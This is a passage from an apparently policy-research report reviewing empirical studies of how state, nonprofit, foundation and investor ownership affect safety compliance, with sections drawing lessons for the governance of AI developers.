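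The main problem with the comparison is that governments don't choose at random which facilities to own. A public hospital may serve a poorer area, and a city may run a waterworks that no company would want. Adjusting for local income and unemployment reduces this problem but can't remove it. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution analysis to every type of large facility, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also disagreed with a 2008 study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, which concluded that ownership made little difference. They thought its results showed several differences between public and private systems. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from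 his and Teodoro's work.

Even if ownership caused the whole gap, knowing who owned a facility would be of little use to a forecaster. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were in violation in a given year. By a rough calculation from Konisky and Teodoro's figures, a forecaster who gave every facility an 11% chance of a violation would have a Brier score of about 0.098. Accounting for public ownership would improve this by only about 0.00001. Past conduct was far more informative. A facility that was in violation one year was about 52 percentage points more likely to be in violation the next, perhaps partly because some violations continued. A forecaster who knew which facilities were in violation the year before could lower the score to about 0.07.

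### Why governments go easy on other governments

Konisky and Teodoro explained the gap by comparing what it costs to obey a rule with what it costs to break it. A private water company that needs a new treatment plant can usually raise its prices, with a price regulator's approval if it is a monopoly. The manager of a city waterworks must persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes, and voters may object. Violations also cost the city less, because a private company may lose customers and market value on top of any fine, while few people can switch to another city's water.

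Punishing a public agency is difficult for the regulator too. A fine takes money from the same people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the agency is rarely realistic. As Konisky and Teodoro put it, the US Environmental Protection Agency "could hardly threaten to put the U.S. Navy out of business". Regulators may also depend on the agency's services or see its managers as fellow public servants.

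Public agencies often have political allies who can overturn a penalty, which gives the regulator another reason not to impose one. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, lost a series of administrative and court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation. In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already concluded that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation might be incompatible.

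In the model of a pledge, state ownership may therefore raise *w*, the weight given to harm, but probably lowers *P*, the penalty for breaking the pledge.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that public facilities break more rules. Only one of the three enforcement results was statistically significant, although it concerned financial penalties, which probably matter most to a violator. Konisky and Teodoro inferred the regulators' motives from the pattern of penalties and earlier case studies, and called for more case studies of how regulators see their own role.

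### American nuclear plants after their sale

People who favour state control of a dangerous technology often fear that profit-seeking owners will neglect safety. The opening of US electricity markets to competition by individual states tested this fear in the nuclear industry. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The sellers had been price-regulated monopolies, mostly owned by private investors. The sales therefore show what happened when private owners came under more commercial pressure, but provide little evidence about state ownership itself. The federal nuclear safety regulator, the NRC, recognised that it had to stop economic pressure from reducing safety margins.

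*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same period. This method removes the effect of anything that altered safety at all reactors equally. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, which had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. The size of the improvement was uncertain because such events are rare.

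In a summary of the study, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners had more to lose from an accident. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so each day of a shutdown costs its owner a large profit. The old utilities had lost less from shutdowns because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that the sales also raised the plants' output by about 10 percentage points. The owners could therefore increase production while apparently reducing accidents, by managing and maintaining the plants better.

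*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) later cast doubt on the improvement. Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of such research, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, a standard measure of reactor safety. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*. The safest conclusion is that selling the plants did no visible harm to everyday safety and may have helped.

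Hausman attached several conditions to her result. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume it rises and falls with smaller incidents. Limited liability means that owners would not pay the full cost of a disaster, so their own interest in safety is too weak. In her explanation, profit encourages safety only because a strong regulator can shut down an unsafe plant. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, because there are few future profits to protect.

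### Local officials and Chinese coal mines

The evidence from China is more about which officials supervised a mine than about who owned it. Until the central government set up a separate safety agency in 2001, the ministry responsible for coal had to both increase output and maintain safety standards. Even after that, local safety boards did most of the enforcement, and they often answered to local officials whose careers depended on investment and economic growth.

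*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) studies what happens when local officials gain more power over mines. In its model, a mine can choose a dangerous production method that is more profitable than a safe one, and a local government that colludes with the mine allows this. The model predicts more deaths when the central government delegates power and when collusion is easy, and fewer when the media expose accidents.

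*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) compared death rates in Chinese coal mines, using provincial data from 1995 to 2005. Local governments had more power over the mines from 1998 to 2000 than in the years before and after, and the paper found that death rates were higher during that period.

The main threat to this inference is that other things, such as the demand for coal, may also have changed between 1998 and 2000. Jia and Nie tried to address this by checking whether the effect depended on the characteristics of the regulators. If collusion was the cause, the effect should be larger where regulators and mines could collude more easily. There is no obvious reason why a national change in demand would produce that pattern.

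"The state" is therefore too broad a description of a controller for forecasting, because a central government may want fewer deaths while the local officials who act for it want more coal.

### Worker deaths at politically connected companies

A company can also gain influence over its regulators by hiring a former official. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied 276 publicly listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, oil refining and construction. It counted 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013, mostly from company reports, the safety agency's website and construction ministry records. It defined a company as connected if one of its top executives had been at least a deputy mayor in its home city, or had held a provincial or central government post of similar rank.

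Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. In a workforce of 10,000, that would be roughly one death every 14 months instead of one every four years. After adjusting for industry, province, sales and other differences, Fisman and Wang still found about three times as many deaths per employee at connected companies. Individual companies also had higher death rates when they employed a connected executive than when they did not.

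State ownership was much less informative about deaths than whether people at the company had once worked for the government. Governments held an average of 18% of the shares in these companies, and more in those with such connections. A larger government stake had no statistically significant relationship with deaths per employee. Companies with a larger stake were more likely to have at least one death during the year, but that measure doesn't account for how many people a company employs.

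Fisman and Wang then looked for signs that connections kept inspectors away. Among companies that gained or lost a connection during the period, the news media reported a major safety violation in 4.6% of the years with no deaths and no connected executive. They reported none in the years with no deaths and a connected executive, although the numbers were too small to rule out chance. In years when workers died, the rate was about 16% whether or not the company was connected. Connections seemed to protect a company until a worker was killed, after which officials had to respond.

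Politically connected companies were more profitable, but their shares fell by as much as 9% relative to those of other companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. Their executives suffered less than shareholders did. In 26 cases, a company lost its political connection in the year after a death, and in 19 of these the departing executive found another senior post. Penalties that fall on shareholders may therefore do little to make managers careful.

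Companies did not hire former officials at random, so Fisman and Wang could not be sure that the connections caused the deaths. A company that expected accidents might have hired an official to deal with the consequences. Investors should then have worried less about accidents at connected companies, but they worried more. Because companies could also have hidden deaths, Fisman and Wang checked accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal. Connected companies had more than three times as many years with such an accident as unconnected ones.

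They also studied "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion if their area missed its safety target. Provinces adopted these rules at different times. In provinces that adopted them during the study period, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies but by only 30% at other companies. This suggests that connections are most dangerous when the officials who enforce safety rules are not penalised for poor safety.

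However, the rules may have had a side effect. Once they were in force, connected companies received fewer pollution fines than other companies, a difference that Fisman and Wang did not find in the period before the rules. They suggested that these companies had stopped using their influence to avoid safety rules and started using it to avoid environmental ones. The evidence is tentative, because the result lost statistical significance when they compared each company only with itself.

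### China's death ceilings

The promotion rules were part of a national programme that began in 2004. The central government wanted accidental deaths to fall by 2.5% a year, according to *Grading teachers by the test* in The New York Times. It gave local officials safety targets known as death ceilings (interview with Fisman in *Staying beneath the death ceiling*, American Economic Association, 2017). Each province had separate ceilings for different kinds of accident, and exceeding one could damage its officials' chances of promotion.

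Suppose a province's ceiling is 500 deaths. Accidents depend partly on chance, so officials cannot control them precisely enough to stop at 499. If officials report honestly, totals of 495 and 505 should be about equally common. If totals just below the ceiling are much more common than totals just above it, somebody has probably altered the figures.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, ran this test on the provinces' reports. In every category of accidental death, they found that reported totals clustered just below the ceiling and dropped off sharply above it. Some officials may have prevented a few deaths late in the year when they were close to the ceiling, but this would be unlikely to produce such a sharp drop in every category.

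The result shows how a target can make reports predictable without making them believable. For example, two provinces might each have a ceiling of 500 deaths. In one, 480 people die, and officials report all of them. In the other, 540 people die, but officials leave out 45 and report 495. A forecaster who expected both provinces to report fewer than 500 deaths would be right, but anyone who relied on the reports would think the provinces were almost equally safe and had both met their targets.

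The clustering doesn't prove that the programme failed. Provinces that also gave city officials a reason to care about safety had larger falls in deaths. Each year's deaths helped determine the next year's ceiling, so a province with few accidents had a reason to exaggerate its total and obtain an easier target. Fisman and Wang looked for this kind of manipulation too and found no evidence of it.

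How much safer Chinese workers became is harder to establish. By 2012, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted or were moving towards "no safety, no promotion" rules, and recorded deaths had almost halved since the programme began. A fall of 2.5% a year would have reduced them by only about 18% in eight years. The improvement could be real, but the rules also gave officials a reason to hide some deaths. Only records that those officials didn't control could show how much of the fall was real.

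### What carries over to AI developers

The reluctance of one government body to punish another is likely to carry over to AI. A government that directs an AI developer, whether in China, the Gulf or elsewhere, would have to enforce safety rules against a project it wants to succeed. In the American data, the regulators were federal and state agencies, and most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. Public facilities paid fewer fines even though the regulator and the violator were usually different governments. A regulator may have even less freedom when its own government directs the developer. The same problem could arise with a private developer if the government came to rely on its models for defence or public services.

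Secrecy would make a state-controlled AI developer harder to predict. In the American records, past violations were a much better guide to safety behaviour than ownership, but outsiders could use them only because regulators published them. Fisman and Wang likewise needed both company and safety agency reports of the same deaths to compare them. If a state classified its developer's test results and accidents, outsiders would have to base their predictions on little more than who controls it.

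Targets could cause similar problems whoever controls the developer. If a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer has a reason to choose a version of the test on which its model scores 48%. Researchers could look for scores clustered just below the threshold, as Fisman and Wang did with deaths. But Fisman and Wang had reports from many provinces over several years, whereas the leading AI developers release only a few major models a year and do not all use the same tests. A more practical check would be to have someone outside the developer choose and run the tests. Varying the tests would also help, since a developer under pressure over one measured danger may take less care with others.

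The comparison between state-owned enterprises and AI developers is weakest where it depends on familiar hazards. Engineers know how to measure air pollution and which equipment reduces it, and regulators have had decades to write the rules. Researchers still disagree about how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities and how well the safeguards work. A state-owned or private AI developer could therefore follow every rule and still release a dangerous model, so its compliance record would be weaker evidence of safety than a waterworks' record is.

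Mines and factories have accidents often enough for researchers to count, but the worst outcomes that AI developers plan for, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, would be rare and might happen only once. Nuclear disasters are also rare, so Hausman used smaller incidents as a guide, but nobody has shown that minor AI failures predict catastrophic ones. A damaged reactor also stops earning money, whereas the developer of a dangerous AI model may be able to keep selling it while other people bear the harm, unless a regulator has the power and the will to withdraw it.

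## Studies of nonprofit and foundation-owned organisations

Hospitals and nursing homes are a good test of Hansmann's theory that people prefer nonprofits when they cannot judge quality. Few patients can tell whether a ward has enough nurses, and a nursing home resident with dementia may be unable to complain. Nonprofit providers do somewhat better than for-profit ones on average, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from ownership. The closest evidence on predictability comes from Denmark, where nonprofit foundations own many companies.

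### Hospital deaths and nurse staffing

The Devereaux meta-analysis of 2002 combined American studies of about 38 million patients admitted to hospital between 1982 and 1995. After adjustment for differences such as how ill the patients were, adults at for-profit hospitals were 2.0% more likely to die than those at private nonprofit hospitals (margin of error 0.3% to 3.8%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at a nonprofit hospital, about 102 would die at a similar for-profit one. Of the meta-analysis's 14 results, six clearly favoured nonprofits and one clearly favoured for-profits. According to Ferguson's *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (2002), the 14 results came from only 12 studies.

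McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, found a larger gap. They studied 941 hospitals in ten US states, using 2024 data on more than a million older patients. At for-profit hospitals, the risk of dying within 30 days of admission was 0.48 percentage points higher for surgical patients and 1.13 points higher for medical patients. About 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. McHugh and colleagues estimated that staffing accounted for 40% to 45% of the difference in deaths.

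Ownership predicted hospitals' staffing better than their death rates. If a forecaster compared one for-profit and one nonprofit hospital and always guessed that the for-profit had less safe staffing, they would be right about 80% of the time. This is a rough calculation from McHugh and colleagues' averages and the spread around them. Always guessing that the for-profit had the higher death rate would be right only about 60% of the time, because deaths depend on much that the owner doesn't choose. If AI developers are similar, knowing who controls one would help more in forecasting how much it spends on safety testing than in forecasting whether its next model causes harm.

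The staffing scores came from nurses' opinions, and unhappy nurses may judge everything about their hospital harshly. The study also covered only one year, so it cannot show what would happen if a hospital changed owners.

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also differ in ways that have little to do with their owners' motives. For example, nonprofits are more often teaching hospitals. Three of the results in the Devereaux meta-analysis excluded teaching hospitals and still showed 1% to 5% more deaths at for-profits. Other differences are harder to account for. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compared about 400,000 American dialysis patients and found that those at nonprofit facilities went into hospital 5% less often. The gap disappeared after adjustment for the patients' characteristics, their region, how long the facility had been under the same owner, and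 whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. However, data on whether they had seen a specialist were missing for about a third of the patients.

The result can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their first stay than those at nonprofits (6.26% compared with 6.53%), but more likely to need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A relapse at home is harder for outsiders to connect to the hospital than a death on the ward, and they may never make the connection.

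*Comparing public and private providers* describes an overview of nine systematic reviews. The overview found that for-profit providers had higher mortality and received higher payments than private nonprofits, but the two did not differ significantly in other measures of quality or in efficiency. Public providers did not clearly differ from either group.

### Nursing homes

Nursing home residents often stay for years and find it difficult to leave, so competition for customers protects them less. Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016), in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, described a meta-analysis of 82 studies. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant measure of quality favoured nonprofit homes. In three, every such measure favoured for-profit homes. The pooled results were:

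| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount or quality of staffing | 11% higher | Yes |
| Pressure ulcers | 9% lower | Yes |
| Use of physical restraints | 7% lower | No |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 10% lower | No |

Two American studies that Ronald and colleagues discussed used distance to account for differences in health between people who enter nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so whether the nearest one is nonprofit or for-profit affects which kind they enter but should have little to do with how ill they are. Using records from almost 14,000 homes, both studies found that for-profit homes sent more residents to hospital. One also found that their residents had worse results for pain, mobility and everyday functioning. This is better evidence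 that ownership itself matters than a simple comparison of residents, but the method fails if nonprofit homes tend to open in healthier areas.

The gap also appears in recent Australian data. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) used records of 205,079 people to compare deaths in the year after entering a home, matching residents with similar health and backgrounds. In cities, the death rate was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones, and in the surrounding regions it was 17% higher. There was no gap in remote areas, where the sample was small. Residents of for-profit and nonprofit homes were about equally likely to need emergency care.

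Government homes in the same study sent fewer residents to hospital than nonprofit homes did, but in the inner regions their death rate was 20% higher. Sending fewer people to hospital could mean that a home prevents illness or that it is slow to call an ambulance.

Some older studies found better outcomes in for-profit care homes. For example, *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes research by Bell and Krivich, who found 3% lower mortality in for-profit homes in Illinois. But they counted only deaths inside the home, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

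### Changes from nonprofit to for-profit

In studies of conversions, the controller changes while the building, the location and many of the patients' circumstances stay the same. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) studied American hospitals from 1984 to 1995, including 133 that changed from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership and 81 that changed in the other direction.

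Picone and colleagues found that one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was 9 percentage points higher than it had been at least five years before the change, when about a quarter of patients died within a year. At three years or more, the increase had disappeared in the main analysis, though an alternative analysis still showed a rise of 5 points. Staff numbers fell most when deaths were highest. The researchers suggested that the new managers cut too many skilled staff, then eased the cuts after seeing the results.

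Deaths did not rise when for-profit hospitals became nonprofit or public, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered, and not just the disruption that any change of ownership might cause. The size of the effect is much less certain. Only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions in the study took place one to two years after a change to for-profit ownership, and the margin of error runs from about 2 to 17 percentage points.

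Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha later found no such harm. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 others, over the two years before and after each change (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their quality and mortality did not change relative to the others (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Jha called ownership status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

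The two-year window covers the period in which Picone and colleagues found the most harm, so the later study should have detected a rise close to 9 points. Either the industry had changed since the 1990s or the earlier estimate was too high. Sloan's findings in *Hospital Ownership Conversions* fall between those of the two studies. Conversion had no effect on deaths in hospital, but complications from pneumonia increased.

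Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Privatization*, estimated that 258 privatisations of government-owned hospitals led to about 920 more deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million annually. Public facilities had higher violation rates in Konisky and Teodoro's data, but this estimate suggests that a public owner can break more rules and still protect patients better.

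Self-reported quality can improve after a sale even when independent measures do not. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* covers 429 American agencies that changed owner between 2016 and 2019, including 60 that became for-profit. Their official star ratings rose by almost half a star within three years, partly because of improvements the agencies reported themselves, but their patients were hospitalised as often as before.

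Conversions also show that nonprofit control can end, and that this is partly predictable. *Does Nonprofit Ownership Matter for Firm Performance?* found that American nursing homes in financial distress were more likely to become for-profit, and that homes that converted then cut their operating costs. A forecaster relying on a nonprofit's promise should therefore look at its finances as well as its purpose. However, a failing home might have cut costs under any owner, which makes the effect of conversion harder to isolate. In the studies that Ronald and colleagues reviewed, homes that became nonprofit were already improving before they changed, so the change in control can't explain all of their improvement.

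### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is an independent nonprofit that owns a business and usually aims to preserve it. Examples include the foundations behind the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Nobody owns the foundation, so no one can demand dividends from it or sell it. An industrial foundation resembles the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a profit-making business, more closely than a nonprofit hospital does.

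*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. The table shows the differences after adjustment for size, industry and profitability. The figure for managers who left after a loss is the sum of two of the paper's estimates.

| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family companies |
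| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation over time in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 percentage points lower | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Odds of closing or merging into another company | About 36% lower | No significant difference |
| Top managers leaving per year, if there was no loss the year before | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Top managers leaving per year, after a loss | About 0.02 more | About 0.07 more |
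| Share of assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 11 percentage points higher | 6 percentage points higher |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.01 higher | 0.01 higher |

These companies had more stable ownership, less debt and, in normal times, more stable management. All three should help a forecaster, because the people who made a promise are more likely to still be there when it has to be kept. But after a loss, foundation-owned companies replaced managers at least as readily as other companies did, and more readily than family companies did. Thomsen and colleagues suggested that owners who run a family business find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. Foundation-owned companies may therefore be most likely to change leaders when money is short, which is also when their promises are hardest to keep.

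The difference in long-term behaviour between foundation-owned companies and other companies was tiny, and most of it came from how the companies financed themselves. Foundation-owned companies scored no better than family companies on investment, and large foundation-owned companies scored slightly worse than other large companies.

About 30% of foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. This comparison favours foundation-owned companies because founders often transfer ownership to a foundation only after about 30 years, so companies that failed early were never counted as foundation-owned. Comparing only companies that reached age 30 reduces this bias. Among those, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the others. Founders may still choose foundations for companies that are already stable,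 and Thomsen and colleagues acknowledged that cause and effect could partly run in that direction.

This research neither measured safety nor had outsiders forecast what the companies would do, so steady ownership is only indirect evidence of predictable conduct. Some of the research also has a possible conflict of interest, because Steen Thomsen received a grant of about 1 million Danish kroner for later work on such companies, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020). He has not presented foundation ownership as sufficient by itself, and wrote in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that it requires exceptional leadership and robust governance.

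The Danish evidence is a weak guide to AI developers for two reasons. First, Thomsen and colleagues thought that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth themselves, whereas the leading independent AI developers depend on outside money. Second, a foundation that exists to preserve a company has a reason to reject any pause that might ruin it, even if the pause would protect the public, whereas the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees are supposed to put a wider mission first. That could make them more willing to accept losing the company, but also harder to predict, because people can disagree about what the mission requires.

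### Benefit corporations and their reports

In many US states, the main check on whether a benefit corporation pursues its stated purpose is a public report. New York, for instance, requires the company to send shareholders a benefit report each year and post a copy on its website if it has one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1708*.

In *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, Murray (2015) collected early benefit corporations' reports by hand and found that fewer than 10% of the companies had complied with this duty. He also doubted that the legal requirements would produce useful reports even when companies obeyed them. Compliance may have improved since, because the legal form was new then and many of the companies were probably small. But start-ups still have little reason to reveal much. *PBC Reporting*, a guide from the law firm Cooley's website Cooley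 GO, advises them to keep their first reports simple and limited to what compliance requires.

Large companies' legal commitments also vary. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compared the charters of all 19 public benefit corporations that had been listed on a stock exchange, excluding shell companies, with those of similar ordinary corporations. The standard legal rules do little to bind a company to its purpose, so a company that wants a firm commitment has to add its own terms. Some charters contained several such terms and others none. Companies whose lawyers had more relevant experience were more likely to include them, which suggests that some weak charters reflect inexperience rather than a plan to abandon the purpose.

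Shareholders are mainly responsible for enforcement. Under Vermont law, they vote each year on whether to approve the benefit report. In Delaware, where OpenAI's business is incorporated, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors fail to balance the required interests, but customers and the public cannot. It is unclear how often shareholders have sued, and they have little reason to do so when directors neglect a purpose that was costing them money.

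An outsider therefore learns little from the label alone, and a company can drop it quietly, as xAI did. A charter term would be a more useful sign if it were hard to remove and someone other than the investors could enforce it.

### When nonprofits behave like their competitors

Nonprofit control seems to matter less where for-profit rivals dominate. Ronald and colleagues reported that some nonprofit nursing homes in such markets shift their focus to revenue at the expense of quality. Where nonprofit or public homes are the majority, quality is generally better across the region, including in for-profit homes.

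The pledge model can explain both this pattern and the average advantage of nonprofits. In that model, who controls an organisation matters only when keeping a promise is costly but affordable. A nonprofit home that keeps a full staff could run out of money if every rival employs fewer nurses and charges less. In a region full of well-staffed homes, a for-profit home that cuts staff too far stands out to families and inspectors. Ownership would matter most in markets between these extremes.

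Location is another possible explanation. Picone and colleagues cited research showing that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals choose different areas, and that the two may offer similar quality within the same local market. If so, some of the apparent effect of ownership is due to location, and a forecaster should consider the local market before considering who owns the hospital.

Competition doesn't always push quality down. After hospitals left government ownership, they took fewer low-income patients, but Duggan and colleagues detected an overall fall in care for these patients only in areas where a few hospitals dominated. Elsewhere, neighbouring hospitals apparently treated them instead. Rivals can replace a service that patients know is missing, but they are less likely to make up for a skipped safety check that patients never knew about. Most of the precautions an AI developer might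 skip are also unknown to its users.

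## Studies of founder-controlled and investor-driven companies

Shareholders usually know little more about a company's safety precautions than its customers do. But they see its profits every quarter, and can sell their shares or replace its managers if those profits are disappointing. Studies of injuries, pollution and deaths suggest that this pressure for profit often weakens safety, although investors can also improve safety when accidents cost them money. A founder with secure control can ignore much of the pressure, but companies with powerful founders have more variable results, which makes them harder to predict.

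### Injuries at companies that only just meet profit forecasts

Investors can react severely when a company's earnings fall short of stock market analysts' forecasts. Shares in eBay fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied whether managers trying to avoid such a drop neglect their workers' safety. They matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the companies that owned each workplace, which gave them more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies. They picked out the companies that had met the forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, because managers there were the most likely to have strained to reach it.

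The median injury rate at these companies' workplaces was 4.24 per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjustment for other differences between companies, the rate at these companies was still 5% to 15% higher.

Injuries rose most where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, or where each employee was producing more. Some companies narrowly meet a forecast by luck, so the comparison probably understates the effect of pressure to meet forecasts. But a busy period could raise both output and injuries without any manager deciding to neglect safety.

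The gap was smaller in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. In the model of a pledge, all three raise *P*, the penalty for cutting corners, without changing the owners' aims.

Earnings pressure can also increase other kinds of harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes later research in which American companies close to their earnings forecasts released about 15% more toxic material. Chinese state-owned enterprises under similar pressure also had higher emissions, so government ownership doesn't remove the problem.

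Analysts may also do some good. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where unions were rare and internal oversight was weak. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on investor calls when more analysts took part. An analyst's questions about accidents can discourage neglect even if the same analyst's profit forecast encourages it.

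Chen and Wittry's *Production and Externalities* (2026) offers a theory of why investors might reward harmful conduct without asking for it. The paper studies profitable decisions that outsiders find hard to observe, such as the aggressive marketing of opioids. According to Altiorem's *Production and externalities*, owners tend to pay managers by results when watching them is expensive, and such pay can encourage practices that harm other people. An AI developer's investors would find it hard to judge the quality of a safety test, but could easily see whether a model came out on time.

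### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. They want financial returns as much as other investors do, but they control the companies they buy and can watch the managers closely. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workers became safer after private equity firms bought publicly traded American companies.

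Cohn and colleagues studied buyouts between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared how injury rates changed from the four years before a buyout to the four years after. The annual rate had been about 6.7 injuries per 100 employees, and it fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the matched workplaces, a drop of 11% to 15%. The improvement began in the second year, which is plausible if new working methods take time to work.

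Employers reported the injury figures and could have started hiding accidents. But the chance that an unannounced government inspection would find a serious violation also fell, by 22% to 29%.

Nursing home residents fared worse under private equity ownership. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients in about 12,400 American homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes. All the homes were for-profit, so this is a comparison between types of investor, unlike the earlier comparisons with nonprofits.

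A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed a 2% rise in deaths during the stay or the following 90 days. However, the homes began admitting healthier patients after the buyouts, which hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest facilities, much as earlier research on nonprofit nursing homes had done. With this method, they estimated an 11% increase, or about 111 deaths in homes owned by private equity firms for every 100 among similar patients in other for-profit homes.

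Changes in staffing are consistent with this result. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks. Care did not appear to worsen for the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients. Gupta and colleagues could not rule out that private equity firms chose homes where a buyout would have unusual effects, and they found that some patients benefited slightly.

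The two studies reach different results partly because owners face different penalties for neglect in the two industries. Injuries to factory workers cost the employer money through fines, lost time and lawsuits. A poor safety record may also deter the next buyer. Cohn and colleagues found that companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Nursing home patients can do much less to punish neglect. Governments provide about 75% of the average home's revenue, and the harm was greatest in homes that relied heavily on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

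The effect of a buyout also depends on who owned the company before. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders traded often, which suggests that the buyouts removed pressure for quick profits. The 2018 version of *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* reported no fall in injuries at companies that were already private. A nursing home that had never been listed was not under that pressure before its buyout, and its new owner demanded more profit.

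Debt may explain some of the rest. Injury rates fell less after buyouts that used more borrowing, although this evidence was imprecise. In nursing homes, interest payments more than tripled after buyouts, and quality fell most in the homes with the largest debts and other liabilities.

The comparison suggests that an AI developer's investors will pay for precautions against faults that customers notice, such as leaked data or unreliable software. They have less reason to pay for precautions against a model helping one stranger harm another. A forecaster who knows only that investors control a developer would need to forecast these two kinds of safety separately.

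### Listed and privately held companies

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared greenhouse gas emissions from American companies between 2007 and 2016. Privately held companies without a private equity owner emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than similar listed companies. The standard deviation measures how widely companies' emissions vary. These private companies were also less likely to receive environmental penalties, though this result was weaker in comparisons of closely matched companies. Companies with private equity owners emitted about as much as listed ones.

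The emissions gap would help a forecaster only a little. If emissions followed a bell curve, someone who always guessed that a listed company emitted more than a private one would be right about 59% of the time. The private group was also small, at about 8% of the companies with emissions data, and included both customer-owned cooperatives and businesses with a few rich owners.

Hart and Zingales's theory of drift towards amoral conduct predicts such a gap, because the owners of a closely held company feel more responsible for what it does. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* uses a different theory to argue that small shareholders want cleaner companies than large ones do. Suppose that pollution does total harm *H*, shared equally by *N* people, and that preventing it would cost the company *C*. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company gains *H*/*N* from prevention and loses *sC*,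 and so supports it if

*H* > *sNC*.

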